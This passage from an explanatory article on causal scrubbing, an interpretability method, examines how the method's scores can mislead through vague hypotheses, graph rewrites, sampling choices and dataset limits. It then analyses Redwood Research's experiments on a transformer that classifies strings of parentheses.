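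The one-node hypothesis is technically correct, as Scheurer and colleagues acknowledge. It describes what the graph computes on these inputs, but not how. One reader argued that careful bookkeeping removes the problem, because the hypothesis covers only the information that leaves the group of nodes, and a researcher who writes this down will not mistake it for a claim about the inside. Scheurer and colleagues agreed in principle, but had found the distinction easy to miss in practice when a function has an "obvious" algorithm. For example, few people who read "x0 is greater than x1" would picture an algorithm with two divisions.

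The missing detail can matter on new data. Another reader pointed out that the two descriptions agree only when both numbers have the same sign. If x0 is −1 and x1 is 2, then 1/x0 is less than 1/x1, but x0 is not greater than x1. The dataset contained no negative numbers, so no swap could reveal the difference. The researchers write that an interpretation is "only as reassuring as the most malicious implementation compatible with it."

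Shlegeris replied that this weakness applies to each node separately. If a single node stands for a whole sorting function, the test doesn't show whether the network uses quicksort or mergesort. But if the researcher breaks quicksort into several nodes and the network really uses mergesort, the hypothesis should fail the test.

A network that sorts the list (3, 1, 4, 2) by mergesort sorts each half and then merges them, so one of its nodes carries the sorted first half, (1, 3). Quicksort instead picks a number, say the first, and gathers everything smaller than it. A researcher who thinks the network uses quicksort might claim that the same node carries the numbers below 3, which are 1 and 2. Under that claim, causal scrubbing may replace the node's activation with its activation on (3, 4, 1, 2), where the numbers below 3 are also 1 and 2. But the node then carries (3, 4), the sorted first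 half of the new list. The network merges this with (2, 4), the sorted second half of the original list, and outputs (2, 3, 4, 4), which is missing the 1, so the loss rises.

Scheurer and colleagues accepted that a more specific hypothesis would solve the problem. It does for sorting, but in their example an obvious way of splitting the node would not be enough. Suppose the researcher adds separate nodes for x0 and x1 and matches them with the nodes of G that compute 1/x0 and 1/x1. Two inputs share a value of x0 exactly when they share a value of 1/x0, so the classes are the same and the hypothesis still passes. Splitting a node helps only if the rival explanations group inputs differently at the new nodes. Quicksort and mergesort group them differently, but x0 and 1/x0 differ only in encoding, which causal scrubbing does not test.

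### Mechanisms that never affect the output

An explanation can also include mechanisms that the network doesn't use. Suppose D in the toy network receives C's activation but doesn't use it. The researcher adds a node C′ to I, matches it with C, and claims that C checks whether x3 is prime. D′ now has three parents but still computes "or" from A′ and B′ alone. The algorithm has to give C a triple that agrees with D's triple on whether x3 is prime. Since C's activation doesn't affect D, the output stays the same and the score remains 100%. C might actually compute x1 + x3, or a constant.

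The invented node does not change the distribution of the draws. The digit x3 is independent of x1 and x2, and the label and the other two checks don't depend on it. D's triple therefore has a 40% chance of containing a prime x3 in each run, independently of the other runs. Over many runs, C receives every combination of digits equally often, just as it does when the hypothesis treats C as unimportant. The scrubbed loss and the entropy are therefore the same whether or not the hypothesis includes the prime check.

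Such inventions pass because causal scrubbing checks only the final output and never compares C's activation with the value of C′. In the extreme case of a network with a constant output, no swap can change the output, so any proposed internal mechanism passes.

One remedy is to delete C′ from the hypothesis and run the test again. If the score doesn't change, the original score was no evidence for the prime check. Wang and colleagues' minimality criterion served a similar purpose for the attention heads in their GPT-2 small circuit. A preference for simpler explanations would also favour leaving C′ out, though it is unclear whether such a preference would eliminate every invented mechanism.

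### Specificity outside the score

Chan and colleagues preferred more specific explanations, other things being equal, but chose not to build this preference into the score. They treated a definition of specificity as out of scope because they aimed to work out what a hypothesis predicts, not to favour some hypotheses in advance. This keeps the score simple, but readers must examine the hypothesis themselves before they can judge how meaningful its percentage is.

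Scheurer and colleagues thought that a procedure for evaluating interpretations should ideally measure how specific they are. They argue that an interpretation that makes a claim about every neuron allows few or no alternative implementations, while a high-level interpretation allows many.

How easy a test is to pass can affect which explanations researchers end up with. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes early experiments with activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another. Good scores were much easier to get this way than with mean ablation, but the resulting circuits were unsatisfying on inspection. The team settled on mean ablation and reported that its circuits still did not fully meet the standard of causal scrubbing. The patching test was lenient because of the type of intervention rather than a vague hypothesis, but a good score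 was misleading in the same way.

A later proposal, *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026), measures an explanation's complexity as well as its faithfulness. Its "compositional description length" is the length of a description of how the model's parts fit together plus the length of an interpretation of what each part means. The first length is objective, but the second depends on who interprets the parts. Their sum is an upper bound on the length of the shortest possible description of the explanation.

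A length penalty would discourage the invented prime check, which makes the explanation longer and improves nothing, but it can also favour vague explanations. "This graph adds up the digits" is shorter than a description of any of the 24 orders of addition and just as faithful to the output, so a researcher who minimised length would choose it over the true order.

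## Which other choices are left to the researcher?

Two researchers can agree about how a network works, state their view in equal detail, and still run different tests. They may draw the network's graph differently, or take irrelevant activations from one input rather than several. They may use different datasets, or disagree about when two values of a feature count as the same. Each of these choices changes which swaps are permitted.

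### Rewriting the network

The graph G only has to give the same outputs as the network, so a researcher can rewrite the network as a different graph before testing a hypothesis. Redwood Research relied heavily on this freedom. Its first hypothesis about the parenthesis classifier reduced a three-layer transformer to a graph with five computations.

One common rewrite is to copy a node. Suppose that in the toy network, A passes the digit x1 to two later nodes, one of which uses only whether x1 exceeds 3 and the other only whether it is even. A node of G can match only one node of I, so that node of I has to carry both facts. If x1 is 8, a replacement must then begin with 4, 6 or 8, and 300 of the 1,000 triples qualify. If the researcher instead gives each later node its own copy of A, 600 triples qualify for the first copy and 500 for the second. Copying A doesn't change the network's outputs,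 but the hypothesis now permits more swaps.

Merging nodes has the opposite effect, as it did when the whole toy network became a single node. If two components both check whether x1 exceeds 3, a researcher can merge them into a single node of G, and both take their activations from the same triple, which has 600 possible replacements when the check passes. If the researcher keeps the components apart and copies the check in I, each component gets its own triple, so there are 360,000 possible pairs.

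A researcher can also split one activation into parts. For example, the activation (3, 4) is the sum of (3, 0) and (0, 4). A researcher who thinks that only the first number matters can make each part a node, keep (3, 0), and take the second part from another input. If that part is (0, 1), the next component receives (3, 1). More generally, a researcher can split an activation into the part that lies in any chosen subspace, meaning a set of directions within the activation, and the remainder.

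The most flexible split writes a component M as an estimate plus an error:

M(x) = f(x) + (M(x) − f(x))

The researcher can choose any function f, because the error term makes up the difference. However, a bad estimate leaves important information in the error term, and replacing that error with one from another input destroys the information. Suppose M outputs 2·x1 + x3/10, and the researcher guesses that it doubles x1. On (5, 6, 7), the output of 10.7 splits into an estimate of 10 and an error of 0.7. If only the estimate matters, the error may come from any triple. Taking it from (8, 0, 4) gives 0.4, so the network receives 10.4, which is close to the original value. If the researcher had guessed that M outputs x1, the error on (8, 0, 4) would be 8.4, and the network would receive 5 + 8.4 = 13.4.

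M doesn't output 13.4 on any triple. Redwood Research preferred resampling partly because it keeps activations ordinary, but after a split it keeps only the parts ordinary, and their sum may not be. Such mixtures can have odd effects. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* cites earlier work in which patching a subspace changed a model's behaviour by activating a dormant pathway, not the one that carried the feature. The score can therefore fall after a split even if the researcher chose the right subspace.

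Chan and colleagues needed rewrites of this kind to handle neurons that serve several purposes at once. Their toy example is a neuron that receives two independent variables, *u* and *w*, and has to estimate a weighted sum of their squares. It computes (cu + dw)² + e, where *c*, *d* and *e* are constants. As a single node, the neuron mixes the two variables, but the researcher can expand the formula:

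c²u² + d²w² + 2cduw + e

The first two terms are useful, and the third is interference between the variables. The hypothesis keeps the useful terms and draws the interference from a random input. The interference is then no longer matched to the inputs that caused it, but its average effect on the loss stays roughly the same, so the score hardly changes. The drawback is that, for a large network, the explanation has to be as big as the network would be if every neuron had a single purpose.

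Some permitted rewrites explain nothing. A researcher could replace the toy network with a lookup table that lists the output for each of the 1,000 triples. The table has no A, B or D, so nothing inside it can be swapped. If the domain consists of just those labelled triples, the researcher could even use the constant 0 as G, because the network's loss is 0 on every triple. The hypothesis that nothing matters recovers 0% of the loss on the original graph but 100% on the constant graph, because no swap can change a constant. The team knew about such rewrites. It meant causal scrubbing to check whether a given explanation is faithful, and left it to researchers to propose explanations that describe a mechanism.

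People disagree about whether this freedom goes too far. A member of Redwood Research's team told a reader that researchers may rewrite a model however they want, as long as the result is equivalent. Someone who had compared causal scrubbing with similar methods objected that, if every rewrite is allowed, a hypothesis is no longer a precise claim about the original computation. The objector was unsure how far to take this, because a network may have no canonical graph, which would make it hard to say what counts as a rewrite.

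The Redwood researcher argued for allowing rewrites because a network has no canonical graph. Attention heads, for example, may not be the right units for describing a transformer. On this view, the choice of graph matters only because a graph shows causal relationships and breaks the network into pieces that are easier to search and reason about. The researcher accepted that some applications require limits on rewrites. For example, someone may want to know whether a network predicts several sensor readings from a single internal representation of the object being measured. A rewrite that gives each sensor its own copy of that representation would hide whether the predictions share one.

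The objection is convincing for lookup tables, whose entries show none of the steps between input and output. It is much weaker for copied nodes, since each copy still computes what the original did. For rewrites between these extremes, a researcher has to argue that the rewritten pieces correspond to something in the network, and the score can't show whether they do. Chan and colleagues wrote that allowing rewrites seems innocuous but is "one of the biggest theoretical problems with this approach". They were referring to hypotheses that rewrite the network in incompatible ways, which nobody knew how to combine.

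*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) suggests how much a flexible rewrite can hide. It concerns causal abstraction, a related framework in which researchers re-express a layer's activations with an "alignment map" before intervening on them. With sufficiently complex maps, the paper's models matched the proposed algorithm almost perfectly, whether or not they could perform the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model. Causal scrubbing also allows any invertible alignment map as a rewrite, because applying the map and then its inverse returns the original activation.

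Researchers in causal abstraction have usually limited the choice by assuming that features lie in individual neurons or, more recently, along directions. Causal scrubbing has no such restriction. A person writing a hypothesis by hand is unlikely to come across a map that fits any algorithm, but an automated search for hypotheses, which Redwood Research also hoped to use, could find one. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* recommends checking whether a map still works on data outside its training set.

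### Drawing irrelevant activations together or apart

Suppose a node V has two unimportant inputs, R and S, and a node Z has two others, X and Y. A researcher could take all four activations from one random input, use one input for R and S and another for X and Y, or draw four separate inputs. Chan and colleagues, who give this example, consider all three options reasonable, but each option tests a subtly different hypothesis. With 1,000 triples, one draw gives 1,000 possible combinations, two draws give a million, and four give a trillion. Separate draws permit every combination a shared draw permits and many more, so they make the hypothesis more specific.

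Whether R and S are drawn from the same triple or separate ones matters when irrelevant activations depend on each other. Suppose V adds up its inputs, and R contributes x3 while S contributes −x3. If both come from the same triple, they always cancel, and the swap has no effect. If R comes from (5, 6, 7) and S from (8, 0, 4), they add 7 − 4 = 3. Over many runs with separate triples, the average square of their combined contribution is 16.5. The claim "R and S don't matter" is therefore true of the pair but false of each one separately, and an informal explanation may not specify which is meant.

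By default, causal scrubbing draws one random input per receiving node, so R and S share a draw, and X and Y share another. Chan and colleagues didn't want a single draw for the whole network because separate draws test more and can make it easier to work out which inputs are still correlated. The first of their two reasons for not separating all four also applies to attention layers. The number of draws would depend on how the graph is written, since merging R and S into one node would reduce it from four to three.

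The second reason is that the team didn't believe the stronger claim. It expected the network to need "somewhat reasonable" inputs, with some of their usual correlations, but didn't know which correlations mattered. If every unimportant activation came from a separate input, researchers would immediately have to add claims about which ones should be sampled together to keep the loss from becoming very high.

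The default reduces the dependence on the graph but doesn't remove it. A researcher could split V into two important nodes, one that receives R and one that receives S. Each would then get its own random input, and the disturbance that had cancelled out would return.

Researchers can also override the default by rewriting the graph. They can merge X and Y, and everything upstream of them, into a single chain so that the two share a draw. They then add to I a matching chain whose value never changes, so any input can supply it. Leaving X and Y as separate nodes keeps their draws separate. A hypothesis may even require one random input for all the unimportant activations in the network.

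The team's two studies used different conventions. The parenthesis study followed the default of separate draws, which raised the score in one experiment even though it permitted more swaps. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* instead paired each example with one other sequence and used that sequence for every part labeled unimportant. It also kept the same pairs in every experiment, so that chance differences between draws would not obscure differences between hypotheses. This makes comparisons within the study more reliable, but an example's unimportant parts all come from the same text, so any interaction among them stays intact. Percentages from the two studies are therefore not directly comparable.

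### What the dataset contains

Every replacement comes from the dataset, so a hypothesis may permit swaps for which no suitable input exists. Redwood Research gives the example of a hypothesis that depends on names at particular places in a text. Web text probably contains only one sequence with a certain first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 and a certain last name at positions 13, 46 and 234. Under the hypothesis, any other sequence with the same names in those places may be expected to do just as well, but the dataset probably has no such sequence to test this with.

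The size of the dataset can have the same effect. In the full set of 1,000 triples, every triple shares its first two digits with nine others. If a researcher tests the network on only 50 triples drawn at random, each has about a 63% chance of sharing its first two digits with no other. Most draws at a node would then fail to test the hypothesis that it carries x1 and x2, even though the network and the hypothesis are unchanged.

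The researcher can avoid this problem by generating matching inputs instead of searching for them. This is easy for the sentences that Wang and colleagues studied, which come from a synthetic distribution, but much harder for ordinary web text. An artificial text with the right names in the right places might be unusual in other ways, and the network might respond to those differences.

Causal scrubbing also can't distinguish which of two features a node carries if they always occur together, because such features permit the same swaps, as "x0 is greater than x1" and the comparison of reciprocals do. For example, if the dataset contains only the 100 triples in which x1 equals x2, "A checks whether x1 exceeds 3" and "A checks whether x2 exceeds 3" both put the same 60 triples in one class and the remaining 40 in the other.

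A more detailed hypothesis can sometimes separate them. If the researcher gives each digit its own node and claims that A uses only x1, the x2 that A receives comes from a random triple. A may then receive 8 as x1 and 2 as x2, a combination that never occurs in the dataset. If A does use x2, its answer will often be wrong and the loss will rise. This works because the network takes the two digits as separate inputs. Two properties of the same word, such as being a name and having a capital letter, are much harder to separate.

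Features that are highly but not perfectly correlated cause a milder form of the same problem. Suppose a node carries one yes-or-no feature and the researcher names another. Each feature is true of half the inputs, and the two agree on 95% of inputs. A replacement that matches on the named feature then matches on the real one with probability 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%. The swap therefore changes the real feature only 9.5% of the time, compared with 50% if the two features were unrelated. Redwood Research warned that causal scrubbing will not detect such a mistake, and in the parenthesis study a slightly wrong feature scored well. The wrong feature may be good enough for predicting behaviour on similar data, but not on inputs where the two features differ.

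The choice of dataset also limits what the hypothesis claims, even if its wording stays the same. For the induction study, the team kept only text ending in one of a chosen set of tokens. *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* notes that this is equivalent to using the whole dataset with a weaker hypothesis that makes no claims about other tokens. Researchers don't always state this choice. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* lists the reference distribution, from which replacements come, among the choices that ablation studies often leave implicit.

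### Exact and approximate agreement

Even a large dataset may contain almost no valid replacements when the feature is continuous. Suppose a component tracks the probability that a text is in French, and the current text has a value of 0.50. A text with a value of 0.52 would be a sensible replacement, but causal scrubbing excludes it just as it excludes a text with a value of 0.90.

When no two inputs share a feature's exact value, a researcher can round the feature, but must then decide how coarsely. If the categories run from 0.4 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 0.6, then 0.51 may replace 0.59 but not 0.49, even though it is much closer to 0.49. Writing the component as an estimate plus an error avoids these boundaries. The estimate stays tied to the exact value, while the error may come from any input, so the test can catch a poor estimate even when no two inputs match. Chan and colleagues found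 this rewrite especially useful for hypotheses about numerical quantities.

Redwood Research admitted that it was inconsistent to require exact matches for swaps while in practice accepting hypotheses that did not perfectly preserve performance. If a small loss of performance is tolerable, a swap between values of 0.50 and 0.52 should be too. Forbidding swaps makes the test easier to pass, so both the strictness about swaps and the leniency about scores can favour the hypothesis.

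The team experimented with a generalised version of causal scrubbing, in which the hypothesis assigns a weight to each possible swap. A researcher might, for example, halve the weight for every 0.02 of difference between two values. If the current input has a value of 0.50 and the others have values of 0.52, 0.60 and 0.90, the algorithm would keep the current input about 65% of the time, and choose 0.52 about 33% of the time, 0.60 about 2%, and 0.90 almost never.

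The researcher now has to choose how quickly the weights fall. If they fall very fast, nearly every draw returns the current input, as under the hypothesis that everything matters. If they hardly fall at all, any input may replace any other, as if the feature didn't matter. The weights can vary smoothly between these extremes, which Redwood Research saw as an advantage because it lets a computer search for good hypotheses by gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks.

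Weights can also disturb the balance that Lemma 1 guarantees. For example, with three inputs whose values are 1, 2 and 3, a researcher might give full weight to the current input, half weight to an input one step away, and none to an input two steps away. If each input is equally likely to be the current one, the middle input is drawn 39% of the time instead of 33%, because it neighbours both of the others. A node of I would then no longer receive its normal mix of values unless the researcher adjusted the weights to compensate.

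The team left the generalised version unfinished because of other conceptual problems, including how to combine two hypotheses. Under exact agreement, the combined hypothesis can permit a swap only if both originals do. With weights, there are several ways to combine them, and the team couldn't tell which was the most principled.

The table shows how each choice affects the number of permitted swaps.

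| Choice | More swaps | Fewer swaps | The team's practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the network's graph | Copy a shared node, or split an activation | Merge nodes | Any graph with the same outputs |
| Draws for unimportant inputs | A separate input for each activation | One input for the whole network | One per receiving node by default, but one per example in the induction study |
| Dataset | Many inputs share each value | Few or no inputs share a value | Replacements only from the existing data |
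| Agreement between values | Rounded or weighted matches | Exact matches on a fine scale | Exact matches, with a weighted version left unfinished |

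## What did the test show about a parenthesis classifier?

Redwood Research first applied causal scrubbing to a network small enough to analyze by hand, which classifies strings of parentheses as balanced, like `(())`, or unbalanced, like `())(`. The team had already developed an explanation of the network in unpublished research. It used causal scrubbing to see how the score, the percentage of loss recovered, changed as the explanation became more accurate or more specific. A simple version with a wrong feature recovered 88% of the loss, and the most detailed version recovered 72%. Making the explanation more specific in one way raised the score, but for a reason the team did not accept as legitimate.

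### The network and its data

The network is a transformer with three layers and two attention heads per layer. Numbering starts from zero, so head 0.0 is the first head of the first layer and head 2.1 is the second head of the last layer. The input consists of a start marker at position 0, a string of up to 40 parentheses, and an end marker. The network classifies the string from the activation at the start marker. Unlike in most language models, every position can receive information from later positions as well as earlier ones.

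The training data consisted of 100,000 labelled strings, and about 92% were random strings of even length. The rest were special cases, such as strings of odd length, and tricky strings that other models had misclassified. For the causal scrubbing experiments, Chan and colleagues used only the random strings, on which the network was 99.99% accurate and had a loss of 0.0003. They did this mostly for convenience, but also because the network did poorly on the tricky strings, and it is easier to explain something a network does well. Random strings are rarely balanced, so the team had added balanced ones until they made up about 26% of the data.

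### The hypothesised algorithm

One way to classify a string is to go through it from right to left and keep track of the nesting depth, adding 1 at each close parenthesis and subtracting 1 at each open one. The string is balanced if it passes two checks:

- the equal-count check: the depth is back to 0 at the left end, so there are as many open parentheses as close ones;
- the depth check: the depth never falls below 0, so every open parenthesis has a close one after it.

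Take `())(`, with the depths counted from the right:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parenthesis | ( | ) | ) | ( |
| Depth | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Share open, from here to the end | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |

The string passes the equal-count check but fails the depth check at position 4, because nothing closes the last parenthesis.

According to the team, the network's own algorithm differs from this one in two ways. First, it uses the proportions in the bottom row instead of the depths. The two are interchangeable, since the depth is below 0 exactly when more than half of the parentheses from that position onwards are open. Second, it also checks whether the first parenthesis is open. This check is redundant in principle, because a string that starts with a close parenthesis always fails one of the other checks. For example, `)(()` has equal counts, but its depth is −1 at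 position 2. Because the same part of the network handles the equal-count and first-parenthesis checks, the team treated them as one, called here the count-and-start check.

The explanation assigns these steps to components as follows:

- Head 0.0 computes the proportion at each position. It averages over that position and all later ones, and it contributes opposite vectors for open and close parentheses, so the average reflects the mix.
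- The MLPs in the first two layers turn the proportions into yes-or-no answers. They produce the count-and-start result at position 1 and a depth result at every position.
- Heads 1.0 and 2.0 copy the count-and-start result from position 1 to the start marker.
- Head 2.1 combines the depth results from all positions and writes the outcome to the start marker.

Averaging is a natural way for an attention head to count. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* later described a similar mechanism, in which one head averages an open-bracket signal over the whole text and writes the result to a single channel of the residual stream. The size of that value represents the nesting depth.

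The team knew before any scrubbing that its explanation was incomplete. It had measured how strongly heads 2.0 and 2.1 pushed the classification of random strings towards "balanced" or "unbalanced". The heads behaved as expected on balanced strings and on strings that failed only the count-and-start check. But head 2.0 pushed about half of the strings that failed only the depth check towards "unbalanced", even though those strings pass the count-and-start check, which head 2.0 supposedly performs. Head 2.1 pushed some strings that failed both checks towards "balanced".

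The table lists the experiments under the team's labels. Each score comes from 2,000 scrubbed runs, and the losses have standard errors between 0.03 and 0.07. The baseline with shuffled labels has a loss of 4.30 and an accuracy of 61%.

| Experiment | Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Heads 1.0 and 2.0 check equal count, head 2.1 checks depth | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
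| 1b | 1a with the count-and-start check | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| 2a | 1b, and the count comes from head 0.0 | 0.55 | 88% | 87% |
| 2b | 2a, and head 0.0 encodes the count along one direction | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| 3a | 1b, and head 2.1 checks depth position by position | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
| 3b | 3a with an adjusted proportion | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| 3c | 3a with the input to head 2.1 in four separate parts | 0.69 | 84% | 87% |
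| 3d | 3a with the input to head 2.1 in two separate parts | 0.81 | 81% | 87% |
| 4 | 2b and 3b together | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

### A wrong feature that scored 88%

The team began with a simpler hypothesis than the one it believed. Under this hypothesis, tested in experiment 1a, heads 1.0 and 2.0 perform only the equal-count check, and the first parenthesis plays no part. The hypothesis covers what these two heads and head 2.1 contribute directly to the final classification, but not how they compute it, and it treats every other contribution as unimportant.

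Each run uses five strings, one of which is the reference input that supplies the label. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 each get their own string that agrees with the reference on the equal-count check, and head 2.1 gets one that agrees on the depth check. Everything else runs on a random string. If the reference is `(())`, for instance, head 1.0 might run on `()()`, head 2.0 on `)(()` and head 2.1 on `()))`.

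Head 2.0 receives the string `)(()`, which has equal counts of open and close parentheses, so the hypothesis permits the swap. But the head also responds to the first parenthesis and outputs evidence that the string is unbalanced. The reference is still labeled balanced, so the loss rises. Consistent with this, the loss in 1a was 1.31 on balanced references and 0.25 on unbalanced ones.

Experiment 1b replaced the equal-count check with the count-and-start check. The score rose from 88% to 93%, and the loss fell to 0.65 on balanced references and 0.18 on unbalanced ones.

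The two checks differ only on strings that have equal counts and start with a close parenthesis. If every string had 20 parentheses and the unbalanced ones were otherwise random, these strings would make up roughly 7% of the data, and the right and wrong features would agree on the other 93%. But these strings would make up about 17% of those with equal counts. With a balanced reference, at least one of heads 1.0 and 2.0 would receive such a string in about a third of runs.

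The network scored higher in 1b even though heads 1.0 and 2.0 had slightly more possible replacements, so an easier test does not explain the improvement. The new feature forbids some swaps, since `)(()` can no longer be swapped in for a balanced reference, but it permits others, since `)(()` is now grouped with the strings that have unequal counts. On the same assumptions, 57% of all pairs of strings agree on the count-and-start check, compared with 53% for the equal-count check.

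Without 1b, however, nobody would have known from 1a's score of 88% that it contained a mistake, as Chan and colleagues acknowledged. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field, also warns that causal scrubbing can misidentify correlated features. A score of 88% is not obviously bad, and an imperfect hypothesis can lose 12 points for many reasons. Experiment 2a got the same score, although it used the right feature and made a more specific claim.

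The team had found the role of the first parenthesis by plotting head 2.0's contribution for each string. Many strings with equal numbers of open and close parentheses fell on the "unbalanced" side, and these were the ones that started with a close parenthesis. The team also suggested running pairs of experiments that differ only in whether a particular component is scrubbed, to show which replacements reduce the model's performance most. Both techniques require a researcher to suspect a particular component or to look at individual strings.

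How much a wrong but correlated feature matters depends on where the network will be used. Li, Wattenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of up to 40 parentheses. Every training string either passed both the equal-count check and the full nesting rule or failed both, and all the models reached at least 99% accuracy on such strings. When the researchers tested strings with equal counts but wrong nesting, such as `))((`, some models accepted them, others rejected most of them, and a third group, all with a single layer, judged them by the first parenthesis alone.

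On the training data of Li and colleagues, causal scrubbing could not have distinguished a component that checks only the count from one that checks the nesting. Redwood Research's data included strings on which the two differ, so 1b could improve on 1a. Li and colleagues also replaced all attention patterns with uniform ones. This lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.5% on average but had large effects on unfamiliar ones, and the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). A component that seems dispensable on one set of strings may therefore matter a lot on another. Redwood Research's scores likewise apply only to the network's behavior on random strings, and the team acknowledged that the tricky ones might need a somewhat different explanation.

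### Where the count comes from

Experiment 1b does not show how heads 1.0 and 2.0 compute their outputs, because each head runs on a whole string and everything upstream of it stays intact. Experiment 2a tested the claim that both heads use only two inputs, both at position 1: the output of head 0.0, which carries the proportion of open parentheses in the whole string, and the original token vector, which shows whether the first parenthesis is open.

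In 2a, the algorithm draws the output of head 0.0 and the token vector from different strings. If head 1.0's string passes the count-and-start check, the output of head 0.0 must come from a string that also passes, but the token vector can come from any string that starts with an open parenthesis, even one with unequal counts. All other inputs to heads 1.0 and 2.0 come from random strings. A run of 2a put ten strings through the network, compared with four for 1a.

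The score fell from 93% to 88%. The team considered this a real loss of explanatory power, but also evidence that the more specific hypothesis was a reasonable approximation.

To check that head 0.0 mattered at all on these paths, the team reran the experiment with that head's output taken from a random string. This still recovered 84%. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 then received no useful information except the first parenthesis, but head 2.1 still ran on a whole string that matched the reference on the depth check, which most random strings fail. The other information that heads 1.0 and 2.0 normally receive therefore contributed about nine points, the difference between 93% and 84%. The claim about head 0.0 accounts for only about four of those points.

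The team suspected that a path from head 1.1 to head 2.0 accounted for some of the rest. Head 1.1 seemed to detect some failures of the depth check and copy this information to position 1, where head 2.0 could read it. This would also explain why head 2.0 pushed so many strings that failed only the depth check towards "unbalanced". Experiment 2a treats this path as unimportant, so scrubbing removes whatever it contributes.

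Experiment 2b went further and specified how head 0.0 encodes the proportion. An attention head's output is a weighted average of one vector for each position it attends to. In head 0.0, these vectors depend almost entirely on whether the parenthesis is open or close and hardly at all on where it stands. All the vectors for open parentheses point in nearly the same direction, and those for close parentheses point in nearly the opposite one (the cosine similarity between the two averages is −0.995, where −1 means exactly opposite). Write *o* and *k* for the average open and close vectors. If the head attends evenly and a proportion *p* of the parentheses is open, its output is about

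p·o + (1 − p)·k

Since *k* is nearly the reverse of *o*, this is close to

φ(p) = (2p − 1)(o − k)/2

The whole output then lies along one direction. It is zero if half of the parentheses are open, points towards *o* if more are open, and points towards *k* if fewer are. For example, if 12 of 20 parentheses are open, *p* is 0.6 and the output is a fifth of the way from zero to *o*.

The team split the head's output into this estimate, taken from a string that agreed on the count-and-start check, and an error taken from a random string. When a string passes the check, *p* is exactly one half and the estimate is zero, so the later heads received only the error from an unrelated string from head 0.0.

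The score stayed at about 88%, which supports the formula for turning proportions into activations. As Chan and colleagues pointed out, the result does not make it more likely that head 0.0 computes the right proportions. If the head computed something else, 2a would already have scored lower.

### The depth check, one position at a time

Head 2.1 is supposed to combine depth results from every position, but in all the earlier experiments it had taken all its inputs from a single string. Experiment 3a set aside the claims about head 0.0 and gave each position its own string. The algorithm first drew a string for head 2.1, then went through it position by position. For position 7, for example, it drew another string with at least seven parentheses and the same depth result at position 7, and took head 2.1's input at that position from the new string.

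The end marker needed its own rule because its activation carried information about the last parenthesis. The team found this by replacing one position at a time and looking for patterns in the strings that caused high losses. Requiring agreement on the last parenthesis lowered the loss by about two standard errors.

Experiment 3a recovered only 77%. Almost all of the added loss came from balanced references, whose average loss was 3.61. Under the hypothesis, head 2.1 classifies a string as unbalanced if even one position fails, so one bad replacement can spoil a run, and a run may have 40 replacements. If 2% of the permitted replacements carried some other sign of imbalance, 55% of runs with 40 positions would include at least one.

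One source of such replacements was head 0.0, which doesn't completely ignore earlier positions. In `((((()`, for example, the string from position 5 to the end is `()`, so exactly half the parentheses are open and the depth check passes at that position. The hypothesis therefore permits the activation at position 5 to be used in a run with a balanced reference. But if head 0.0 gives a fifth of its attention to the four open parentheses before position 5, its average is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, which looks like a failure.

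In experiment 3b, the team changed the feature to match. It estimated from the attention pattern how much weight, *b*, head 0.0 gives to earlier positions, separately for each position and string length, and replaced the proportion with

adjusted proportion = b × (share open before the position) + (1 − b) × (share open from the position onwards)

The depth check now fails wherever the adjusted proportion exceeds one half, so position 5 of `((((()` no longer counts as a pass.

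This changes the answer for some positions, but the interpretation still classifies every string correctly. If a string has equal numbers of open and close parentheses, then whenever more than half of the later part is open, less than half of the earlier part is. Head 0.0 gives the later part more weight than its length alone would, so the adjusted proportion exceeds one half exactly when the original one does. If the numbers are unequal, the string is unbalanced regardless of the depth check's result.

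The score rose from 77% to 84%, with the improvement specifically on balanced references. Using the adjusted feature in the less specific 1b, however, did not change the loss significantly (0.30 to 0.33). The same inaccuracy had no significant effect when head 2.1 ran on one string, but lowered the score by seven points when it ran on up to 40. Small errors in a feature may therefore show up only when the graph is fine enough for them to accumulate.

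### The combined hypothesis

Experiment 4 combined 2b and 3b into one hypothesis, which could mix up to 51 inputs in a single run. It recovered 72% of the loss, but the scrubbed loss of 1.22 was still worse than that of a constant guess. Redwood Research concluded that the hypothesis was subtly wrong in several ways, either because it left out paths that carry information or because it identified the features imperfectly.

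The team observed that 1.22 is roughly the sum of the losses in 2b and 3b, 0.53 and 0.68. But both of those already include most of the 0.30 loss of 1b, the hypothesis from which they started. Compared with 1b, 2b adds 0.23 and 3b adds 0.38, while the two refinements together add 0.92, considerably more than the sum of their separate effects. One likely reason is that the network is very confident on intact strings. It can often classify a string correctly despite one misleading signal, but a second may lead it to a confident wrong answer, which incurs a high loss.

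Damage to several parts can also add up in this way because the parts can do the same job. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) identified 26 components that complete brackets in a much larger model. The eight attention heads in its first layer were redundant, and removing all eight together did far more harm than the individual removals combined. Testing the parts of a hypothesis one at a time can therefore make the whole hypothesis look better than it is.

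### A higher score from separate draws

At each position, the residual stream that feeds head 2.1 is a sum of five terms: the token vector and the outputs of two attention layers and two MLPs. Experiment 3a took all five from one string. In two further variants, the team specified which of the five mattered, and the result was surprising.

In 3d, only the outputs of the first attention layer and the two MLPs matter. All three come from one string that agrees on the depth result, while the token vector and the output of the second attention layer come from a random string. In 3c, the three important terms are also separated, each coming from a different string that agrees on the depth result.

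| Experiment | Strings per position | Drawn together | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3a | 1 | all five terms | 77% |
| 3d | 2 | the three important terms; the two unimportant terms | 81% |
| 3c | 4 | each important term alone; the two unimportant terms | 84% |

Both variants are more specific than 3a, so they should have scored the same or worse. Instead, the score rose with the number of separate draws.

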